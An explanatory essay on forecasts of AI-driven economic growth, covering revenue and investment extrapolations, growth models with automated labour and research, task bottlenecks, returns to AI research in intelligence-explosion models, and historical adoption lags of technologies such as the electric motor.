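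The table shows what happens if this revenue triples every year. US GDP is roughly $31 trillion.

| Years from now | Combined revenue | Share of today's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $135 billion | 0.4% |
| 1 | $405 billion | 1.3% |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | 4% |
| 3 | $3.6 trillion | 12% |
| 4 | $10.9 trillion | 35% |
| 5 | $32.8 trillion | 106% |

Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project, so tripling would be a slowdown. The group's median estimates for growth at the leading company are five- to sevenfold a year. At fivefold annual growth, the two companies' combined revenue would reach 11% of today's US GDP in two years.

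Either AI revenue growth slows sharply within a few years or the economy changes. AI revenue equal to 12% of GDP would not necessarily raise GDP by 12%. If companies pay for AI by cutting wages and other costs, total output may hardly change while a large share of income moves from workers to AI companies. If all the extra revenue is new US output, it adds between 3 and 4 percentage points a year to growth over the three years. Growth would then be between 5% and 6%, well above the official forecasts but below the 10% in the three claims. AI companies also sell to customers abroad, so some of the effect would appear in other countries' GDP.

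Investment faces the same limit. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies plan to spend 77% more than in 2025. The $725 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI and some outside the US. If it kept growing at 77% a year, it would reach $4.0 trillion in 2029 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is 23% of today's US GDP, while all private investment in the US, including houses, factories and machines, is currently less than 20%.

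Electricity may take longer to become a limit, but new power stations and transmission lines are slow to build. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI puts the largest operating site at about 946 megawatts. If that capacity doubled every year, it would match the average power use of the entire US, roughly 480,000 megawatts, by 2035.

These limits lead some forecasters to expect slower progress after about 2030. If spending on AI chips grows by 77% a year and a dollar buys 35% more computation each year, computing power grows 2.4-fold a year. Once spending can grow only as fast as an economy growing 2% a year, computing power grows 1.4-fold a year. Since the capabilities index rises with the logarithm of computing power, the part of its growth that comes from computing power falls by more than 60%.

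Reinforcement learning could reach a similar limit sooner. It started as a small part of training, so companies could increase its share quickly, but once that share is large, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizon growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR, by contrast, saw no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the 12 months from October 2026, though with little confidence.

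The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, said in a reply to a reader that its model also has computing power and the number of researchers growing more slowly the further ahead it goes. In August 2026 Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The first figure implies a chance of about 24% a year. If the automated coder has not arrived by 2030, the second implies about 13% a year over the next five years. The annual chance falls partly because inputs grow more slowly and partly because a milestone that has not arrived by 2030 is probably harder than it looked in 2026.

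## Growth models in which machines replace labour

AI spending can't outgrow the economy for long if the economy itself keeps growing at 2% a year. If AI could do people's work, though, the economy might grow much faster. Standard production theory gives a first estimate of how much, starting from the equation

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour and A is TFP. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to owners of capital and to workers. We can hold A constant and ignore research to see the effect of extra labour alone.

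Suppose AGI counts as labour and doubles the workforce every year. With a labour exponent of 2/3 and capital held fixed, output grows by 59% a year (2^(2/3) = 1.59). Cunningham does the same calculation in his 2026 draft and gets one third, which is too low. He may have used capital's exponent by mistake.

His example starts with 100 million AGIs, each equal to one worker, and doubles their number every year. He expects roughly that many top-end AI chips to exist in 2030, so he assumes one chip can do one person's work. Adding 100 million workers to a US labour force of about 165 million would raise output by 37%. The next year's doubling would raise it by only 24%, because the number of people doesn't double. Annual growth would then approach 59% as AGIs increasingly outnumbered people.

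Higher output also allows more investment in capital. Suppose the economy invests a quarter of its output, starts with capital worth 3.5 years of output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If the workforce doubles every year, output growth rises from 60% in the first year to 73% in the fifth and 94% in the tenth. By then, output would be more than 280 times its starting level. Some limit that the equation leaves out would surely slow growth before that, but a shortage of workers would no longer be the obstacle.

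### Workers that an economy can build

In an ordinary economy, investment adds capital but not workers. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%, while the cost of replacing worn-out capital doubles. Eventually replacement takes up all investment, and growth stops unless technology improves or the population grows. If investment can also buy machines that do the work of people, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The economy can then keep growing at the same rate by investing the same share of its output.

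Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how cheap AI workers would have to be. Let c be the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work, and s the share of output that the economy saves and invests. With no technological progress at all, output grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

They estimate c from the computation that a human brain performs, about 10^15 operations a second. At the chip prices they use, that much computing power costs about $15,000. The condition then holds if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, a normal rate for Western countries. Delays of a few years between investment and new AI workers lower the growth rate only slightly.

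This estimate is right at the threshold, so the result is sensitive to it. Growth in the model is proportional to s × c^(−0.7). If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation as a brain, growth would be about 6% instead of 30%. Cheaper chips would raise growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu conservatively hold chip prices constant.

They also review nine counterarguments and find none decisive. They see about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. By the consistency rule, someone who accepts that estimate must give explosive growth at least about a 50% chance if widespread automation happens.

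Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence in their estimate, because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Matt Clancy, who debated Besiroglu in Asterisk, made the same point. The further a model is applied from the setting it was built to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter.

### Bottleneck tasks

The main economic argument against explosive growth is that real production involves many different tasks, and a shortage in one can hold up the rest. The production equation simplifies this by treating all labour as interchangeable and assuming that plentiful labour can make up for scarce capital fairly easily.

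Charles Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, points out that the computer on your desk has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but you are not 100 million times more productive. *On not feeling the AGI* gives an example from farming, quoting the economist Benjamin Jones on an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Corn became so cheap that such feats hardly affect GDP, and agriculture's share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of percent.

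The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5. If x and y are the amounts of each task compared with today, then

Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y).

Making the first task ten times as productive raises output by 82%. Making it infinitely productive removes the first term and leaves Y = 2, so output only doubles. Doubling over 35 years is growth of 2% a year. With an elasticity of 0.2, the limit is lower, and infinite productivity in half the tasks raises output by just 19%. This matches the figure in Jones's earlier example, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour.

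These calculations assume that everyone stays in their old job. If all the workers replaced by machines move to the second task, its output doubles too. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output then quadruples, which means growth of 4% a year over 35 years. If the same change took only five years, output would grow by 32% a year. A bottleneck limits how much a given amount of automation can add to output, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly automation happens.

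In 2018 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which AI continues a long history of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, the model can produce ordinary growth even when machines do nearly all tasks, because the tasks that humans still do limit output.

Let h be the share of tasks that only people can do. When machines do the other tasks very cheaply, the human tasks alone limit output. As h shrinks, the same number of people are spread over fewer tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is then proportional to 1/h², so it grows by about 2% a year when h falls by 1% a year. Automation can therefore continue for decades without growth accelerating, provided it removes a steady fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Once h reaches zero, human tasks no longer limit output. Automating research can also make growth accelerate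 in this model.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure these effects in US data. They divide production in several important sectors into tasks and estimate that capital's productivity at these tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automating a task therefore helps mainly by moving it from a slowly improving person to a rapidly improving machine. A Markus' Academy summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

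The results are preliminary. The abstract of a February version, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a gap of 5 points or more, though it compared slightly different quantities. Jones and Tonetti explain in their slides for a January talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), that the method also assumes firms automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. If firms instead automate the technically easiest tasks first, the same history could imply a different contribution from automation.

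Jones and Tonetti then use their estimates to simulate the future. On one path, output in 2040 is only 4% higher than without faster automation, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. That is equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Growth might still explode, but perhaps only after 2100.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 on the fastest path, called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the rapid improvement of computer chips. Both this path and the slow one include bottlenecks, so bottlenecks alone don't keep growth near 2%. The slow path also requires automation to proceed at about the pace of recent decades. Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner than Jones does, and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

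The calibration is the most contestable part because nearly all of its more than 40 years of data predate today's AI systems. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues that recent progress may have changed relationships the model treats as fixed. That is possible, but the data also cover personal computers and the internet, which many people expected to transform productivity. The simulations are a fair guide to AI that resembles those technologies, but a much weaker guide to AGI.

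### Limits that remain with AGI

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. For example, computers can solve equations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which equations to solve. Cunningham replies that AGI able to do every task would remove this kind of bottleneck.

His reply doesn't cover definitions of AGI that leave out physical work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive work. These jobs employ 62% of US workers. Suppose AI did all of this work at no cost, and the people who had done it moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well. The table gives a rough calculation of the resulting output, assuming labour earns 60% of income today.

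| Elasticity of substitution | Output with today's capital | Output once capital has fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times today's | 3.4 times today's |
| 0.5 | 2.1 times today's | 7.1 times today's |

If the change took 20 years, it would add between 1% and 10% a year. A forecaster who defines AGI in terms of cognitive work only can therefore reasonably expect modest or very fast growth, depending on the elasticity and how quickly firms build new capital.

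Other limits would remain even if AGI could do physical work.

Workers need physical capital, so a billion AGIs with today's factories might not produce much more than 100 million would. If capital earns a third of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, unlimited labour with today's capital would only triple output. But the extra output would pay for more factories. If the investment and depreciation rates stayed the same, output would then grow by about 16% a year. Scarce capital could therefore keep growth below the 30% threshold, but growth would still be well above 2%.

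If each of Cunningham's 100 million AGIs used one kilowatt, they would need 100,000 megawatts, about a fifth of average US power use. After three more doublings, they would need more than the country uses today. More efficient chips would help, but annual doubling would soon depend on how fast people or machines could build power stations.

The supply of land and minerals is fixed, so it will eventually limit growth. How soon depends on how easily other inputs can replace them. Suppose these fixed resources account for 5% of costs and the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs is 0.5. Output can then rise at most 20-fold, which would take about 11 years at 30% a year, although growth would slow well before output reached that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits allow.

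Resource limits are also a problem for forecasts of ordinary growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who notes that another century of growth at 3.5% would make the world economy about 30 times as large. He thinks the world lacks the resources to reach that size by producing more of what it produces now. At 30% a year, the economy would become that large in 13 years, leaving far less time to find substitutes.

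Erdil and Besiroglu accept that rules on AI could prevent explosive growth, but they think this would probably require lasting cooperation between governments, because any government that broke the agreement could gain so much. Cunningham likewise expects people to find ways around rules that hold back such large gains. This argument is weaker for a single country than for the world, since local rules about medical licences, building permits or power lines could slow US growth for years without any global agreement.

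Demand for human services might limit growth, since people might still pay for a human teacher or therapist even if a machine did the job equally well. Cunningham replies that the output of everything else could still double every year. He also points out that for two centuries people have been replacing goods and services provided by other people with machine-made ones, such as recorded music and factory-made furniture.

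Measured growth depends on how people spend their money. If nine-tenths of spending went on human services whose output stayed constant, and the output of everything else doubled every year, GDP would grow by about 7% a year. That is more than three times the ordinary rate of 2%, so growth would stay at 2% only if human services took up well over nine-tenths of spending.

These limits make 30% growth much less certain, but none of them alone makes 2% growth the obvious result of AGI that can do all work, including physical work. Several could apply at once, and the simple calculations treat them separately.

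### Estimates based on the tasks AI can do now

Most of the lowest published forecasts estimate how much current AI could save on the tasks it can do, using a formula that Acemoglu made popular:

gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving.

Acemoglu sets the first two inputs at 20% and 23%. MIT Sloan reports that he finds a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 15% of the cost of each affected task. GDP rises somewhat more, by about 1.1% and at most 1.8%.

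Aghion and Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula and get a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. Their estimates range from about 0.07 points a year, which matches Acemoglu's estimate, to 1.24. The formula multiplies its inputs, so making each one a little more than twice as large produces the tenfold gap between his estimate and their median, without requiring a radically different view of AI. For example, if 43% of tasks are exposed, 50% of those are worth automating and the saving is 31%, the gain is 6.7%.

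The disagreement is hard to settle because all three inputs are uncertain. The share of tasks that AI can do is likely to change over ten years as models improve, so Acemoglu's estimate could be right for the systems he studied but far too low for 2034. Neither estimate is much use for predicting what AGI would do, because both start from a list of tasks that AI can partly take over.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

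Korinek and colleagues use a version of the same formula but let AI's abilities and use increase quickly. Their paper, which Anthropic published through its own institute in September 2026, presents three scenarios for the US economy at the start of 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
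| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model treats all work as tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. AI can affect only cognitive work. It either helps a worker do a task or takes the task over, and displaced workers must look for jobs elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so capital owners receive nearly all the extra output.

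Growth reaches 15% only if AI spreads very fast. The paper estimates that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for about 10% of those, or 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share rises to 30%, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. In this scenario AI also more than doubles productivity wherever people use it and creates no new tasks for people.

The growth also depends heavily on new capital. In the extreme scenario, TFP is only 13% higher than it would have been without AI, but the capital stock is 56% larger. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of GDP. Building it by 2030 would take about half of GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. That is more than twice today's total private investment in the US.

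Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more new capital than past saving rates would produce in five years. They reason that the economy mainly needs computers, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. This seems too optimistic for so much capital. If they make capital harder to add, the extreme scenario's gain in GDP falls from 32% to 21%, and even that version needs extra capital worth more than a year of GDP.

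Other simplifications could make the scenarios too cautious. The model leaves out advances in robotics and most of the ways AI could speed up research. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model with stronger effects. In that model, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI has automated about 50% to 70%. The researchers were surprised that growth rose so quickly.

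The Anthropic Institute also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, but not how fast the economy would grow. Running the answers through the model gave median growth of 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario. Few people probably realise that their expectations about AI imply growth that fast, and some might change their answers if they did.

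### A baseline of 4% to 5%

Moll and Imas reach a similar growth rate while expecting AI's abilities to improve very quickly. Even their baseline of 4% to 5% a year would require a large change in how the economy works.

At 4.5% growth a year, output after 15 years would be 1.94 times today's level, compared with 1.35 times at 2%. AI would therefore have to make output 1.44 times what it would otherwise be. With an elasticity of 0.5 and capital that keeps pace with output, AI could achieve this by doing a sixth of all work for free, or by doing about half of it at 2.2 times today's productivity, the gain in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. With no extra capital, AI would have to do about 30% of all work for free.

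Growth of 10% a year for 15 years would require a factor of 3.1. AI working at 2.2 times today's productivity couldn't supply that even if it did all the work. Sustained 10% growth would therefore require much larger gains on each task, or an economy that keeps adding both capital and AI workers rapidly.

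## Growth models in which machines do research

An economy that can build its own workers can grow quickly even if technology does not improve. The fastest forecasts also assume that AI will speed up technological progress, starting with AI itself, because better AI systems can do more of the research that produces the next ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

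Some researchers ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed fixed. This would require much more than AI helping with AI research, which it already does.

### The threshold for accelerating progress

In the semi-endogenous equation, the growth rate of technology is c × S^λ × A^(−β), where S is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, C. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research one chip can do in a year. The research workforce is then S = C × A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what happens when we put this into the equation:

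growth of A = c × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research, so the threshold is r = 1.

When λ = 1, A^β rises each year in proportion to that year's research, so A is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r = 1/β, where r is the return. Doubling cumulative research therefore multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Doubling it again takes twice as much new research, so the second doubling happens faster only if efficiency has more than doubled.

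Suppose the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months, and the AI researchers switch to the improved software at the end of each doubling. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| Round | Months taken, r = 1.5 | Efficiency after the round | Months taken, r = 0.5 | Efficiency after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.8 times | 12 | 1.4 times |
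| 2 | 8.5 | 8 times | 17 | 2 times |
| 3 | 6 | 23 times | 24 | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 4.2 | 64 times | 34 | 4 times |
| 5 | 3 | 181 times | 48 | 5.7 times |

With r = 1.5, the first five rounds take 34 months, and the infinitely many later rounds would take another seven months in total. With r = 0.5, the first five rounds take more than 11 years.

No real process could finish infinitely many rounds of the feedback loop. Ord shows that efficiency can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero, and he thinks this time will probably reach a minimum first. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up for a while, settle at a constant but very fast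 rate, and eventually level off.

Progress could be very fast even below the threshold. If λ = 1, a tenfold increase in research effort makes progress ten times as fast at first, whatever the value of r. The return r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

### Estimates of the return to AI research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), does this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They conclude that r is probably above 1, so progress would accelerate once AI could do all AI research.

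Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets his own estimate beside theirs and others by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
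| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below the threshold. The estimates also share evidence, since Davidson and Houlden say their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier work.

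Tadepalli argues that a single measure of the return to research is not enough. The usual models imply that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks. Progress accelerates without limit in his model only if the returns on both are above 1.

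For efficiency, he estimates that AI software has improved about 2.5-fold a year while staff at the leading companies has grown almost 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms, 0.92/0.86, gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he estimates a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. When he draws all the uncertain inputs at random, both returns are above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence.

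The efficiency result depends heavily on which evidence he uses. His 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The one with the most weight measures how quickly better software has cut the cost of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, and used alone it gives a return of about 1.4. Another, from Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale and gives about 0.1 on its own.

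The capability result is less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli infers the share of research AI can do from METR's time horizons, using the 96 tasks for which METR has timed people directly. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But only 15 of the tasks take longer than four hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research. Ord points out that a time horizon could become infinite while AI still lacked skills the tasks do not test, such as creativity.

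### Experiments as a bottleneck

A more efficient AI researcher can produce more ideas on the same chips, but testing those ideas means training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If computing power for experiments is counted as part of research effort, the growth of effort rises from 0.86 to about 1.15 in Tadepalli's units, and his efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.8, below the threshold.

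How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers, as Tadepalli reports. If all research computing counts equally, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so thought replaces experiments easily. If the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models matters instead, the elasticity is about zero (−0.10, with a standard error of 0.18).

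Suppose thought accounts for a third of research costs and experiments for two-thirds, and AI then makes thought 100 times as plentiful. Research output rises about 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

Eth and Davidson accept that scarce computing power would slow AI research, but they think it might not stop the acceleration. Better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so researchers could run more and more of them on the same chips. This works best if small experiments show what will succeed in large models, but results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they often may not. Of the roughly 6,900-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues account for between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on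 scale. If future improvements are similar, researchers with a fixed number of chips could struggle to find them.

Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his 49% is probably too high if they are a serious bottleneck. It could also be too low, because AI might become much better than people at choosing which experiments to run, and his model includes this only as a gain in efficiency on that one task.

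Training data and human judgement could also run short. In a July note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group write that they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much gains in AI capability speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

### How much AI research AI does now

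Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is already speeding up the company's work. It also says that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable.

Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright describe the method in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). They divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or apply them to another company.

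In Tadepalli's model, if AI did 26% of research tasks and people did the rest, research output could be at most about 2.2 times what people would produce alone, even if AI did its tasks in unlimited amounts. At 50% the limit would be 5.9 times, and at 80% it would be 62 times. A rising share could therefore have little visible effect at first and a large one later, though these figures leave out the help AI gives on tasks it doesn't lead.

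Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, which is compatible with Anthropic's finding because METR's range was wide and AI may have caused only part of the speed-up.

A faster pace would not prove that the feedback loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic and gives it a reproduction number, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger effect in the next development cycle. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for instance if research is very productive for other reasons. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

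Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the loop. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. With the index rising 15 points a year, research productivity would have to grow about eightfold a year to meet the threshold, while their estimate implies 3.6-fold growth. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger.

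That 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and such reports have been well above METR's measurements. If research productivity had only doubled over 15 points, the gain would be 4.7% a point. But an average over the whole period understates the current gain if the effect is growing. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose". Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can never settle whether growth will explode, since the return may change later. A figure below the threshold today is therefore evidence against an explosion now, but only weak evidence against one in 2028.

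### From faster software to faster economic growth

AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so making it ten times as fast would add little to GDP directly. The larger effects depend on what the improved AI can do in other sectors. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at optimising its own training and raising its scores on research benchmarks without getting much better at running a hospital or a building site.

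If the improvements are broad, they could increase the supply of AI workers without any new chips. Erdil's figures imply that Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could do as many calculations as about 4 million human brains. If an AI worker initially needs as much computation as a brain, a 100-fold gain in efficiency would let those chips run about 400 million workers, more than twice the US labour force. They could do only cognitive work, though, so the limits from physical tasks, factories and power would still apply.

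AI could also speed up research in medicine, energy, materials and other fields. If research effort across the whole economy rises tenfold and then stays constant, with λ = 1 and β = 2, technology growth jumps from 2% to 20% a year, then falls to 6.7% after five years and 4% after ten as ideas get harder to find. If thought becomes ten times as plentiful but laboratory experiments and clinical trials do not, growth rises only to about 3.6%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on thought and experiments.

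To avoid this decline when β = 2, research effort has to rise by at least 2% for every 1% improvement in technology. Better AI could supply part of that increase, and spending some of the extra output on more chips and laboratories could supply the rest. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both effects, as well as how progress in one field helps research in others. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, even if none could alone. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

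The six years begin only once software research is fully automated, which no company has yet reported. The 5% may also be harder to reach than it sounds if the other sectors depend on slow physical experiments. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances quickly enough, so the result depends heavily on a speed of automation that nobody has observed outside software.

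In their review of models of an economy that automates essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, while automating research would speed up the shift to faster growth but might not cause it alone. A software breakthrough could therefore come well before an economic boom if robots and factories lag behind.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. Eth and Davidson think the first systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better AI within months. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the loops outside AI software may take five to 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if it meets the technical conditions. If AI overtook human AI researchers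 in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a delay of five to 20 years would put the economic acceleration between 2032 and 2047.

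## How fast earlier technologies and AI have spread

The most common reason people expect ordinary growth despite very capable AI is that useful technologies take decades to change an economy. Firms have to find out what a new machine is good for, retrain their staff and replace equipment that still works. This argument doesn't depend on doubting AI's abilities, so someone can expect AGI by 2030 and still expect growth near 2% in 2040.

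### Adoption lags since 1820

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated it for 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. The average lag was 45 years. A draft of the same study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gave an average of 47 years and a median of 35. Two later studies extended the method to more technologies and found similar averages, 42 years in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) and 41 in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

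Few countries have records of when firms first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the amount in use, such as the tonnage of steamships. In their model, use grows fast at first and then slows, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. They fit the curve to American data, assume that it has the same shape everywhere, and work out when each country started. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788, they estimate that adoption began in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. In almost a third of cases, the method puts adoption more than ten years before the invention, and they drop those results.

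The average lag across 166 countries is weak evidence of how long AI will take to spread in the US, because the US and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than other countries did. But the lag ends when a country starts using a technology, which can be long before most of its firms do.

Lags have also become shorter. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the data, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later spread 4.3 years faster. Part of this trend may come from the data ending in 2003, which means they can't show a lag of more than 23 years for something invented in 1980. But lags shortened at almost the same rate before 1950, when this problem was much smaller. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend can't continue forever. At 4.3 years per decade, a lag of 100 years for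 an invention of 1788 would shrink to zero for inventions made around 2020.

A constant lag makes a country poorer without making it grow more slowly. If the frontier grows by 2% a year, a country 45 years behind has 41% of the frontier's income but the same growth rate. If the frontier sped up, that country would speed up 45 years later. A long adoption lag is therefore a reason to expect fast growth to arrive later, and concluding that it will never arrive requires another argument.

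### Electric motors in American factories

The electric motor is the best-known example of a technology that spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. By 1899, according to David (1990), only 3% of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power down to each machine. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes how owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Many then moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for several machines. The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand under a shaft, so owners could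 arrange them in the order that materials moved through the factory. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, and workers could change one department without stopping the rest.

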